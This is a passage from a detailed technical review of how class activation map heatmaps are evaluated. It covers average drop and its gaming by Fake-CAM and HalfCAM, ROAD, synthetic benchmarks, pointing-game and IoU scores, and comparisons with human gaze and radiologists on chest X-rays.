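If the model's confidence falls from 0.8 to 0.6 when only the highlighted area of an image remains, the drop is 0.2/0.8 = 25%. If confidence in a second image rises from 0.5 to 0.6, its drop counts as zero. The average drop over the two images is 12.5%. The increase in confidence, which is the share of images whose confidence rises, is 50%. A good map has a low average drop and a high increase. The earlier figures for this test, such as Fusion-CAM's 13.3%, are average drops.

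Papers do not always print the same formula. Domeniconi and colleagues divide by the masked confidence, which would make the first drop 33%.

Deletion and insertion use only the order of the pixels, but average drop also depends on how bright the map is. Domeniconi and colleagues raised every value of one Grad-CAM++ map to the power of 1/8. This kept the order of the pixels but changed a heat of 0.1 to 0.75, so most of the image reappeared. Such a change can lower the average drop without adding any information about which pixels matter.

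### Fake-CAM and ADCC

Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, took this weakness to its limit. Their "Fake-CAM" has a value of 1 everywhere except the top-left pixel, which is 0. It explains nothing, but it keeps almost the whole image. They compared it with real methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. These are the results for VGG-16:

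| Method | Average drop (lower is better) | Increase in confidence (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | ADCC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.15% | 45.5% | 0.329 | 0.357 | 0.01% |
| Grad-CAM | 66.4% | 5.9% | 0.111 | 0.196 | 53.5% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 32.9% | 20.1% | 0.088 | 0.366 | 75.7% |
| Score-CAM | 26.1% | 24.8% | 0.095 | 0.470 | 81.7% |

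Fake-CAM had the lowest average drop on all six networks in the study and the highest increase in confidence on four of them. Its increase in confidence is close to 50%, probably because blacking out a corner pixel raises confidence about as often as it lowers it. Fake-CAM scores poorly on deletion because nearly all its pixels tie, so they are removed in an arbitrary order. Insertion is a less reliable check, since Fake-CAM beat Grad-CAM on that metric with VGG-16.

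ADCC, the remedy that Poppi and colleagues propose, combines average drop with two other measures:

- Coherency: the software makes a new heatmap from the masked image and correlates it with the original one, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- Complexity: the average value of the map, which is almost 1 for Fake-CAM.

ADCC = 3 / [ 1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/(1 − average drop) ]

For Grad-CAM on VGG-16, the three values are 0.692, 0.157 and 0.664, so ADCC is 3 / (1/0.692 + 1/0.843 + 1/0.336) = 0.535. ADCC is a harmonic mean, so it is close to zero if any one part is close to zero, which is why Fake-CAM fails. ADCC can also change how real methods rank. On the two ResNeXt networks, Grad-CAM had the worst average drop but the best ADCC, because its maps were much less complex.

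The two added measures, coherency and complexity, also have problems. A method that drew the same map for every image would get a perfect coherency score. The complexity measure penalizes a map for covering a large part of the image, even when the model uses that much of it.

Domeniconi and colleagues found a way to game ADCC as well. Their "HalfCAM" is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel of 0 and one of 1, so applying it only dims the picture. It has a coherency of 1 and a complexity of 0.5. If dimming lowers confidence by 10%, ADCC is 0.73, close to the 0.75 that Grad-CAM scored on ResNet-50 in the earlier study. On 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks, HalfCAM's average drop and ADCC were comparable to those of real methods.

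Cai adds a reverse test, which shows the network only what the map leaves out and counts a large drop in its score as good. Fake-CAM would pass this test too, because it leaves out only one pixel, and showing the network just that pixel would cause a large drop.

### Why Score-CAM and Opti-CAM do well on average drop

Both Score-CAM and Zhang and colleagues' Opti-CAM set their weights using the class score of masked images, which is close to what average drop measures. A low average drop is therefore weaker evidence of faithfulness for these two methods than for others.

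This doesn't account for all of Score-CAM's success. Among the real methods that Poppi and colleagues compared, it had the lowest average drop on all six networks and the best deletion score on four. But its lead was smaller on deletion. On ResNet-50, its average drop was 8.6%, against 12.8% for Grad-CAM++, and its deletion score was 0.133, against 0.141.

Fusion-CAM also uses masked scores. Its average drop on ImageNet was half Grad-CAM's, but Dekdegue and colleagues recorded a slightly worse deletion score (0.193 against 0.182). When Taimeskhanov and colleagues tuned Opti-CAM for a low average drop, it still highlighted the region their network could not use.

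### What replaces a removed pixel

Removed pixels have to be replaced with something, and no replacement is neutral. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier might mistake an oval region revealed on a plain background for a balloon. They use a blurred background for insertion because it softens the edges of the revealed region. For deletion they use a constant value, because a good classifier can often infer what was in a small blurred region from its surroundings. Black, the average colour and blur each produce a different image, so the choice can change which method scores best.

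The shape of the removed area can also reveal the image's class. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) trained a network to classify images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using only the masks that mark which pixels were removed. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

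They also ranked eight explanation methods in two ways, by removing the most important pixels first and by removing the least important first. A good map should do well on both tests. When they replaced the removed pixels with the dataset's average colour, the two rankings were unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01.

Their solution, ROAD (Remove and Debias), replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, using weights of 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones. If neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves for all of them together. It then adds slight noise. The gaps are then harder to recognise, and the correlation between the two rankings rose to 0.58. An older remedy was to retrain the network on images with pixels removed. ROAD gave similar rankings without retraining, in less than 1% of the time.

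ROAD only reduces the problem. The eight methods tested were all versions of integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, so the study does not show how much CAM rankings would change. Removing pixels according to a CAM map tends to take out large connected areas, with real pixels only at their edges, and the filled-in patch may still be easy to recognise.

Domeniconi and colleagues turn ROAD into a single score. They remove 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels, once starting with the least important and once with the most important, and average the difference in confidence between the two orders. If confidence is 0.7 after removing the least important 20% and 0.2 after removing the most important 20%, the difference at that step is 0.5. HalfCAM scores poorly because it barely ranks the pixels. They also propose ARCC, which is ADCC with ROAD in place of average drop.

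### A sign-language classifier and a random control

A deletion or insertion score means little without the score of an uninformative map for comparison. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a small CNN to recognise 38 hand signs and tested its heatmaps on 200 images, using blur to replace pixels. As a control, they also scored a random ranking of the pixels.

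| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Average drop (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 | 53.7% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 | 97.4% |
| Random order | 0.211 | 0.605 | Not reported |

Adding pixels in random order is enough to reach an insertion score of 0.6 on this task. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ both scored clearly higher than random order, which supports the claim that the highlighted areas contain information the network uses. Grad-CAM ordered the pixels better than Grad-CAM++ for this network.

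Ahmed and Syfullah go further and conclude that the highlighted region is the evidence the network relies on. But random order is an easy control to beat, because removing scattered pixels leaves much of the hand recognisable for a long time, whereas following the heatmap removes the hand as a block. Removing a fixed blob from the centre of every image might also beat random order, without using the model. A stronger control would move the same heatmap to another part of the image, or use a central blob of the same size.

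The scores also can't show whether the background matters. Dimming everything outside the Grad-CAM area cut the network's confidence by more than half, either because the network uses some of what was there or because dimmed images are unlike its training images. Putting the same hand in front of a new background would test this more directly. The scores also can't show which finger the network used to tell two similar signs apart, since each cell of the map covers 16 × 16 pixels.

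The two methods may rank differently elsewhere. Ahmed and Syfullah attribute the 97.4% drop for Grad-CAM++ to maps that cover only the fingers and leave out context. The Grad-CAM++ paper had reported the reverse order on ImageNet, with an average drop of 36.8% for Grad-CAM++ and 46.6% for Grad-CAM.

### Synthetic images with known causes

Artificial images avoid the replacement problem because researchers can remove an object and render the scene again. For *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) created 50 species of cartoon-like bird, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. The training images include birds with missing parts, so the network has already been trained on images like that of a bird without a beak.

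Hesse and colleagues measure how important a part is by how much the class logit falls when the part is removed, then compare this with the heat on each part. If removing the beak lowers the logit by 5 and removing the tail lowers it by 2, a map with more heat on the tail than on the beak ranks the two parts incorrectly. They also check whether a map includes all the parts that matter, and whether it changes correctly with the class.

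They tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method:

- Grad-CAM seemed to work better on the CNNs (VGG-16 and ResNet-50) than on a vision transformer.
- Grad-CAM and RISE tended to miss relevant parts, possibly because their maps are coarse and the parts are small.
- Every method was weak at showing how much each part mattered, even when it found the right areas.
- The order of the methods changed from one network to another.

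Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that even here they only approximate each part's true importance, because they remove one part at a time. If the beak alone or the wings alone are enough to identify a bird, removing either one changes little, so both look unimportant.

Domeniconi and colleagues used synthetic images to test the scores themselves. They placed small circles, squares and triangles on crowded *Where's Waldo?* scenes, with the same mix of backgrounds for every class, so the networks could identify the class only from the shape. The networks reached about 99% accuracy. Using ten explanation methods, including five from the CAM family, the team checked how closely each score tracked the match between map and shape. ARCC tracked it most closely and average drop least closely. On FunnyBirds, average drop again came last, while ARCC and ROAD were about equal.

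ARCC may have led on the shapes partly because it rewards compact maps and the shapes are small. The comparison also assumes that a network uses the whole shape, although one corner might be enough to tell a triangle from a circle. The CAM maps came from early layers, so the results may differ for the usual last-layer maps. The poor result for average drop is more convincing, because it appeared on both datasets and agrees with the Fake-CAM result. When a paper's main evidence for a new CAM method is a low average drop, a ROAD or deletion score is the first thing to look for.

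## Scoring a map against human annotations

A simpler way to score a heatmap is to compare it with a box or outline that a person drew around the object, which needs no extra runs of the model. Many papers present the result as evidence that an explanation is correct, although the scores are borrowed from object localization.

### Three scores and their settings

Intersection over union (IoU) compares two regions, so software first has to turn the heatmap into a region by applying a threshold. There are several ways to set it:

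- A fixed rule keeps, for example, everything above 20% of the map's maximum. *READ* (2026), a paper on explaining video classifiers, keeps the hottest 25% of each map.
- Otsu's method sets a separate threshold for each map, at the value that splits its pixels into two groups with the least variation inside each group. It doesn't use the annotations.
- Tuning tries many thresholds and keeps the one that gives the best overlap with the annotations. Draelos and Carin tried every value from 0.02 to 0.98 in steps of 0.02, and chose the best one separately for each method, class and network.

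If the annotations are boxes, the thresholded region also has to be converted into one or more boxes. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) joins touching pixels into regions, discards regions smaller than 16 pixels and draws a box around each of the rest. It keeps at most ten boxes per image, ranked by their regions' average heat, and applies the same steps to every method.

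The pointing game needs no threshold. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* to test whether a map can pick out one kind of object in a crowded scene. A map scores a hit if its highest point falls on an object of the right class, and the final score is the average of the hit rates for all classes. The researchers widened each annotated region by 15 pixels to make the comparison fairer to CAM, whose maps are coarse.

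Coarse maps can also have an advantage, because a whole block of pixels may share the maximum. *Playing the network backward* (2026) points out that Quantus, a widely used software library, counts a hit if any of those pixels is inside the object. When the paper averaged every map over the same blocks of 16 × 16 pixels, the leading methods' scores moved closer together.

The third score is the share of the map's heat that falls inside the annotation. Wang and colleagues introduced it alongside Score-CAM and called it the energy-based pointing game. They used only images that had a single bounding box for the class and in which the object filled no more than half the picture. On 1,000 ImageNet images, Jung and Oh measured 47.8% for Grad-CAM, 51.1% for Score-CAM and 52.4% for LIFT-CAM.

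### A map on which the scores disagree

Suppose a boat fills the four central cells of a 4 × 4 grid, shown in bold, and a heatmap has these values:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Row 2 | 3 | **10** | **6** | 3 |
| Row 3 | 3 | **6** | **6** | 3 |
| Row 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The highest value is on the boat, so the pointing game counts a hit. The boat contains 28 of the 61 units of heat, or 46%. The intersection over union (IoU) depends on the threshold. At 20% of the maximum, 15 cells remain, four of them on the boat, so the IoU is 27%. At 50%, only the four boat cells remain, so the IoU is 100%. At 70%, only one cell remains and the IoU falls to 25%. Otsu's method puts the threshold between 3 and 6, so it also gives an IoU of 100%.

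Now take a second map with 10 in the top left corner, 6 in each boat cell and 0 elsewhere.

| Score | First map | Second map |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | Hit | Miss |
| Heat inside the boat | 46% | 71% |
| IoU, threshold at 20% of maximum | 27% | 80% |
| IoU, threshold at 50% of maximum | 100% | 80% |

Either map can win, depending on the score and the threshold.

This happens with real maps too. Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of their method, one of which subtracts the evidence against a class to make the map more selective. With GoogLeNet, the selective version scored 85.1% in the pointing game on PASCAL VOC 2007, compared with 79.3% for the plain version. But when they drew boxes on ImageNet, the selective version had an error rate of 57.0%, compared with 38.7% for the plain one. A map that marks only the most distinctive part of an object is good for pointing but bad for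 drawing a box around the whole object. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) gives a similar explanation for its own maps, which led the pointing game on photographs of birds and pets while Score-CAM led on average IoU.

### The scores of a centred blob and a random map

A centred blob can score well even though it uses neither the image nor the model, as it did in Choe and colleagues' comparison. In the boat example, a blob over the four central cells would get full marks on all three scores. Zhang and colleagues measured this effect by scoring a baseline that always points at the middle of the image. They also reported results on a difficult subset, in which the object's class covers less than a quarter of the image and at least one other class is present.

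| Pointing game | VOC 2007, all | VOC 2007, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.5% | 42.6% | 27.7% | 19.4% |
| CAM with GoogLeNet | 80.8% | 61.9% | 41.6% | 35.0% |

CAM beat the centre point everywhere, but on the full VOC set most of its score was available without looking at the picture.

A useful map should at least score higher than a random one. The chance that a random point hits the object equals the object's share of the image area, and evenly spread heat puts that same share inside the object. In the ImageNet images that Nishankar and colleagues used, the boxes covered 59% of the picture on average, which explains why a random point scored about 61%. Eight of the eleven methods they tried on ResNet-50 scored at least 92%, so the scores did little to distinguish those eight.

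They then measured the share of heat inside the object's exact outline, a test on which a random map scores 18%. About half of Grad-CAM's heat was outside the object, even though its pointing-game scores were almost perfect. On ResNet-50 it scored 58%, compared with 98% in the pointing game. This was level with VarGrad, a pixel-level gradient method. On the transformer Swin-B it scored 51%, compared with 100% in the pointing game.

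Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, compared localization with a deletion test, using a detector built to find fully AI-generated photographs in product reviews. They also tested it on photographs with local AI edits. On 368 edited photographs, they measured how precisely each map picked out the edited pixels. The best map only matched a centred blob, which contains no information about the detector. In the deletion test, the blob did no better than a random map on edited photographs and worse than one on fully generated photographs. The gradient-based CAM variants showed no advantage over the random map either.

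### What the scores assume

The argument for using overlap to test an explanation has four steps:

1. The model based its answer on the object.
2. The annotation covers what the model used, and little else.
3. A faithful map therefore puts its heat inside the annotation.
4. So the more heat a map puts inside the annotation, the more faithful it is.

Jung and Oh state the assumption openly when they write that a dependable map can be expected to overlap with the object. Draelos and Carin object that most such experiments leave it unstated. Expecting this overlap presupposes that the model used the object, which is partly what people make heatmaps to check, since a model may have used the water instead of the boat.

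The second step can fail even when the first holds. A model may use only a small part of the object, or the annotation may be in the wrong place. Kuturin and colleagues used the region that an editing tool was asked to change as their annotation. For one of the tools, a median of 34.5% of the changed area lay outside that region.

The fourth step doesn't follow even if the first three are true. A faithful map of a model that uses the object will overlap with it, but so will a centred blob. Sorting the earlier boat-and-water cases by whether the map is faithful shows what a score could mean:

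| The model used | The map is | Overlap with the object |
|---|---|---|
| The object | Faithful | High, unless the model used only a small part |
| The object | Unfaithful | High or low, depending on where the error puts the heat |
| The background | Faithful | Low |
| The background | Unfaithful | High if the error happens to put the heat on the object |

A low score can occur in every row, so it can't show whether the model or the map is at fault. A high score rules out only the third row. It can still occur when the model used the background and the map happened not to show this.

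If a classifier relied on the surroundings in a third of the VOC 2007 images and on the object in the rest, a perfectly faithful map would score about 67% in the pointing game. Always pointing to the centre of the image scores 69.5%, so the test would rank the centre point above the correct explanation.

Akter and colleagues report a low score whose cause is unclear. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise three types of brain tumour in MRI scans. For pituitary tumours, it was correct about 95% of the time, but the highest point of its Grad-CAM map fell inside the tumour in only 7.1% of scans, and only 3.2% of the heat fell there. Earlier researchers had found that cues outside the tumour are enough to predict its type in this dataset, so the model may well have used them. Averaging the gradients did not cause the low score, because Grad-CAM at the last layer of a ResNet-50 gives the same map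 as CAM. But a hot cell outside the tumour can still contain information from inside it. Akter and colleagues conclude only that classification accuracy and localization provide different information.

### A less faithful map with better overlap

Draelos and Carin showed that the scores can rank two methods in the wrong order. They compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on PASCAL VOC 2012, using two networks. For these networks, HiResCAM provably gives each cell's contribution to the class score and Grad-CAM does not, so a good test of explanations should favour HiResCAM. They scored both methods against 2,148 object outlines, with a tuned threshold for each.

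| Network | Grad-CAM, mean IoU | HiResCAM, mean IoU |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 variant | 29.4% | 28.9% |
| ResNet-34 variant | 31.8% | 29.1% |

Grad-CAM scored higher on both networks, but the differences were small and varied by class. On the DenseNet variant, Grad-CAM led in only 11 of the 20 classes, and HiResCAM was well ahead for birds (31.4% against 25.4%). On the ResNet variant, Grad-CAM led in 13 classes, by as much as 8 points for sofas. One clear case of a less faithful map scoring higher is enough to show that a higher IoU doesn't prove a better explanation, but these results don't show that less faithful maps usually overlap better.

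Human judges also preferred the less faithful Grad-CAM maps. Draelos and Carin's online workers mostly found these maps bigger and rounder than the HiResCAM maps, but also judged them more focused on the object for 18 of the 20 classes. For sofas, workers chose Grad-CAM as more focused in 80% of answers and HiResCAM in 13%. Asking people which map fits the object better is in effect asking them to estimate overlap, so it has the same weakness as an overlap score.

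### When overlap is informative

If a map is known to be faithful, its overlap with human annotations can be used to judge the model. Draelos and Carin took HiResCAM's IoU scores of about 29% as a sign that both of their networks partly relied on the background and on objects that often appear together. That interpretation is reasonable, but the score doesn't measure the share of evidence inside the object, because a coarse grid also lowers the IoU.

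Researchers can combine the pointing game with a test that uses the model. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) recommends this for finding classifiers that have learned an effective but unexpected way to recognise a class. Suppose the highest point of a boat map is on the water. If removing that water sharply lowers the "boat" score, the model probably caused the miss, but if the score doesn't change, the map probably did. A single hit rate hides individual misses, which *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) suggests may be the most informative cases because they can show that a classifier uses an unexpected part of the image.

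The grid pointing game, which Rao and colleagues used to compare methods at the same layer, makes the first assumption safer. The target is the entire photograph of the class being explained, so heat on the water around a boat counts as correct. The game needs no hand-drawn boxes. It also removes the advantage of a centred blob, which on a 2 × 2 grid falls equally on all four photographs and scores 1/4, the same as a uniform map. A method that draws the same map for every class averages exactly 1/4 over the four classes.

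*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses a stricter score that counts only pixels whose importance is guaranteed to survive small changes to the image. CAM and Grad-CAM scored almost perfectly when only the top 10% of pixels counted, but CAM-type methods did worse than random when applied at the input layer.

The grid weakens the assumption but doesn't remove it. In Rao and colleagues' grid with two similar dogs, covering parts of the second dog changed the score for the first dog's class, so a faithful map should have marked both. They found that many maps that appeared to fail this test highlighted features the network might have used. Their version with disconnected photographs avoids the problem, but it requires altering the network.

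### Comparing maps with human gaze

Some researchers compare heatmaps with records of where people looked. Agreement between the two is a form of plausibility, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines as how convincing an explanation is to people. The paper warns that when an explanation has legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst outcome. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, also places localization scores under plausibility.

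*There is More to Attention* (2025) argues instead that plausibility should come first, because heatmaps are made for people to interpret, and that agreement with gaze still gives some insight into the model. That standard is fair for a map meant to guide a person's eye, but wrong for one meant to reveal that a model has learned a shortcut, because such a map should look surprising. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues that an implausible explanation is not necessarily worse, and that plausibility should never be the only measure.

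Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, compared maps with gaze on photographs of birds, chest X-rays and faces showing emotions. They trained the networks only to classify, so any agreement was not a result of training on gaze. These are the average correlations with gaze for three CAM methods on ResNet-50:

| Images | Grad-CAM | Ablation-CAM | Score-CAM |
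|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Faces | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

On chest X-rays, Score-CAM's maps matched human annotations much better than Grad-CAM's. But on a standard ResNet-50, Grad-CAM's last-layer map divides the class score among its cells, while Score-CAM's does not. As with HiResCAM, the map that more closely reflects the head's computation was the worse match for human annotations.

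Agreement with gaze can also rise while a model gets worse. When Stefani and colleagues kept most of a vision transformer's pretrained weights fixed instead of training all of them on the X-rays, the similarity between its heatmaps and the gaze maps rose from 0.48 to 0.65, while its accuracy fell from 81% to 74%. That similarity score compares how the two maps distribute heat over the whole image. But correlation, another measure of agreement, fell from 0.16 to −0.04.

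Vision Mamba, which is neither a CNN nor a transformer, had the highest similarity on the X-rays, at 0.82. It also had the lowest accuracy of the individual models, at 64%, and its maps had about zero correlation with gaze. Stefani and colleagues interpret the high similarity and near-zero correlation as a sign that the maps highlight the right region with the wrong intensities. Heat spread almost evenly over the X-ray could produce the same combination.

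On the faces, people looked mainly at the nose and the area around the eyes, while the CAM maps were hottest around the mouth and cheeks. The ResNet-50 still classified 96% of the expressions correctly. If those maps are right, the network relies on parts of the face that people look at less, and a map that matched their gaze more closely would be less faithful to the network.

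## Comparing heatmaps with radiologists

In medical imaging, researchers can test heatmaps and experts on the same localization task. Two groups of radiologists independently outline a disease on each image, and the agreement between the groups sets a realistic target for the heatmap. Researchers began making this comparison several years after heatmaps became common in medical papers.

### From CheXNet to cleared products

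In *CheXNet*, an early example of CAM in radiology, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) trained a 121-layer DenseNet on ChestX-ray14, a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. On 420 test images, the model's F1 score for pneumonia, which combines precision and recall, was 0.435, compared with an average of 0.387 for four radiologists. The paper also shows six class activation maps. In the captions, a radiologist credits the model with a correct finding on every image, but the paper gives no localization score. One of the six patients had a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) and a chest tube. Because doctors use such tubes to treat collapsed lungs, a network can learn to recognise the tube instead of the disease.

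Grad-CAM is now the most common explanation method in several medical fields. Reviews from 2026 give these counts:

- *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging* found Grad-CAM or other CAM variants in 21 of 32 studies.
- *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* found that Grad-CAM accounted for 36 of 76 uses of an explanation method.
- *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* found visual methods, such as Grad-CAM, in 163 of 305 studies that explained a model after training.
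- *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* found Grad-CAM in 31 of 127 studies, typically to illustrate which regions the model focused on.

*A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that only 40 of 213 studies offered an explanation of their models' predictions.

Papers that include heatmaps often show a few examples without testing them. *An explainable dual-branch transformer–ConvNeXt framework for robust lung histopathology classification* presents maps of representative cases as evidence that its model attends to diagnostically relevant structures. Lee, Fox and colleagues (2024) were more cautious in *Development and validation of a deep learning model*. They trained a tuberculosis model for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on 152,012 X-rays and used heatmaps to show suspected abnormalities, but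 said they had not formally tested localization.

Commercial products offer less explanation than research papers do. McNamara, Yi and Lotter (2024), in *The clinician-AI interface*, examined 104 AI products for interpreting medical images that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared between January 2016 and October 2023. Of these, 59% only flag urgent cases and do not mark where the problem is. Most products that offer some explanation mark a location with a box or heatmap. The published totals combine boxes and heatmaps, so we cannot tell from them how many products use a CAM method.

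### The CheXlocalize benchmark

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) carried out the most detailed comparison between heatmaps and radiologists, using CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital. Two radiologists outlined ten findings on a test set of 668 X-rays from 500 patients, and these outlines served as the ground truth. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. Both groups knew which findings were present. The team also released outlines for a separate set of 234 X-rays as CheXlocalize.

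The team tested Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and integrated gradients on three CNNs: DenseNet121, ResNet152 and Inception-v4. They tested four more methods on DenseNet121 alone: Eigen-CAM, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation, and occlusion, which covers one square of the image at a time. They averaged the maps from several trained copies of each network. They set the thresholds for IoU with Otsu's method and measured the hit rate with the pointing game.

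Grad-CAM with DenseNet121 generally did best, so the team compared this combination with the three radiologists. On average, its IoU was 24.0% lower than theirs and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. These differences are relative, so an IoU of 0.38 would be 24% lower than one of 0.50.

In the study, Grad-CAM had a significantly lower IoU than the radiologists on five findings and a significantly higher one on two, atelectasis and consolidation. Its hit rate was significantly lower on seven findings and significantly higher on none. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, a news article about the study, says that heatmaps "consistently underperformed" radiologists, which is true of the averages but not of every finding.

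In *Beyond Diagnosis*, Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2025) list hit rates for nine of the ten findings. They also calculate how often a randomly chosen square of the image would be a hit, which roughly reflects the size of the finding.

| Finding | Images | Grad-CAM | Radiologists | Random square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) | 175 | 90.3% | 97.2% | 16.0% |
| Widened central chest (enlarged cardiomediastinum) | 297 | 81.8% | 95.7% | 20.2% |
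| Fluid in the lungs (edema) | 83 | 74.6% | 76.9% | 18.1% |
| Air spaces filled with fluid or other material (consolidation) | 35 | 73.8% | 51.0% | 10.4% |
| Fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion) | 120 | 50.7% | 71.8% | 8.6% |
| Partly collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) | 177 | 50.1% | 87.0% | 9.5% |
| Hazy or white areas (airspace opacity) | 309 | 49.8% | 55.9% | 8.6% |
| Air around the lung (pneumothorax) | 10 | 39.2% | 100.0% | 7.5% |
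| Lung lesion | 14 | 29.0% | 85.0% | 8.9% |

Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the radiologists for atelectasis, but the highest point of its heatmap missed the finding half the time. The radiologists evidently agreed on where the atelectasis was but not on its edges. Grad-CAM's higher IoU is therefore weak evidence that it located atelectasis better. For consolidation, the human benchmark was low, since even the radiologists' points fell inside the reference outlines only about half the time.

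The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for lung lesions, where Grad-CAM's IoU was 76.2% lower and its hit rate was 65.9% lower. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 14 images, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference in hit rate runs from 35% to 92%.

The tenth finding, support devices, includes tubes, catheters and pacemakers. The classifier recognised them very well. Its AUROC was 0.969, which means that a random image with a device had a 96.9% chance of scoring higher than a random image without one. Yet Grad-CAM's IoU was only 0.163 and its hit rate 35.5%. The coarse grid could explain much of this. A tube one tenth as wide as a heatmap cell fills about a tenth of each cell it crosses, so marking exactly the right cells would give an IoU of only about 0.1. The heatmap's highest point can also fall in the right cell and still miss the tube.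 The low scores therefore do not show that the network ignored the devices.

### Size, shape and confidence

Saporta and colleagues inspected the maps with a radiologist and noticed that Grad-CAM often merged separate patches of disease into one large area, spread past anatomical boundaries, and included healthy tissue around complicated shapes. *CLARiTy* (2025), which presents a vision transformer for locating disease on chest X-rays, also describes Grad-CAM's maps as often large and regular in shape.

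The team then fitted regression lines to measure these effects. IoU rose by 0.57 from the smallest example of a finding to the largest. It fell by 0.43 from the least to the most elongated, and by 0.26 from the most to the least rectangular. The number of separate patches had no clear effect on IoU. Part of the size effect is expected because a large target is easier to hit. But Grad-CAM also fell further behind the radiologists on small and complicated findings. Saporta and colleagues suspect that the maps' low resolution is the cause. A 14 × 14 map stretched over an X-ray 2,000 pixels wide has cells about 143 pixels across.

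IoU also rose with the model's confidence, with a rank correlation of 0.29 across all findings. Some of this correlation arises because the team replaced the highlighted region with an empty one whenever the model's probability fell below a threshold, so any finding the model missed had an IoU of zero. When they instead used the hit rate, only on images where the finding was present, confidence was related to localization for four of the ten findings.

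### Is the model or the method at fault?

Saporta and colleagues point out that a localization score can be poor because the model used the wrong evidence, because the heatmap misrepresented a good model, or both. Their "nightmare scenario" is that people reject a sound model because of a bad heatmap. They conclude that heatmaps do not reliably show where a model finds its evidence.

Grad-CAM at DenseNet121's last feature maps is the same as CAM. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, confirmed this on eight X-rays, where the two maps differed by at most 0.000015 against a peak value of 31. If Saporta and colleagues used the same layer, averaging the gradients did not cause the poor scores. The remaining explanations are evidence outside the outlines, the coarse grid, and cells that contain information from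 elsewhere in the image.

### Transformers and vision-language models

Chapagai and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer networks. They trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on ChestX-ray14, then tested them on 520 findings from the CheXpert benchmark. Grad-CAM's hit rate was 57.5% for the DenseNet and 38.1% for the transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. On X-rays from two hospitals in Hanoi, with boxes as the reference, the hit rates were 32.7% for the DenseNet and 22.4% for the transformer.

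The transformer classified the CheXpert images nearly as well as the DenseNet, with an average AUROC of 0.803 against 0.824, so much of the difference in hit rate may come from Grad-CAM rather than from the evidence the model used. The transformer's Grad-CAM maps were almost uniform and agreed poorly with those from LIME, which hides groups of pixels, and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. LIME and SHAP agreed fairly well with each other. Chapagai and colleagues did not test methods designed for transformers.

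Models that combine images and text can also name a location. Gosai and colleagues laid an 8 × 8 grid over the CheXpert test images, told each model which finding was present, and asked for the square where it was most prominent. Averaged over nine findings, the hit rate was 49.7% for GPT-5, 39.1% for GPT-4 and 17.7% for MedGemma, a medical model, compared with 59.9% for Grad-CAM and 80.1% for radiologists. Scoring differed slightly for the models' squares, which counted as hits only if at least half of the square overlapped the finding. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results do not cover current models. The answers also do not explain a diagnosis, because the researchers supplied it.

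GPT-4's hit rate on enlarged hearts was 89.1%, close to Grad-CAM's 90.3%, because it consistently chose squares near the centre. A high hit rate for a disease with a fixed location can therefore reflect general knowledge of anatomy more than the content of the image.

In *XBench*, Luo, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested heatmaps from seven models related to CLIP. The maps localized large, well-defined findings reasonably well and small or diffuse ones much worse, as in the CheXpert study. Heatmaps from models pretrained on chest X-rays matched radiologists better than those from models trained on general images.

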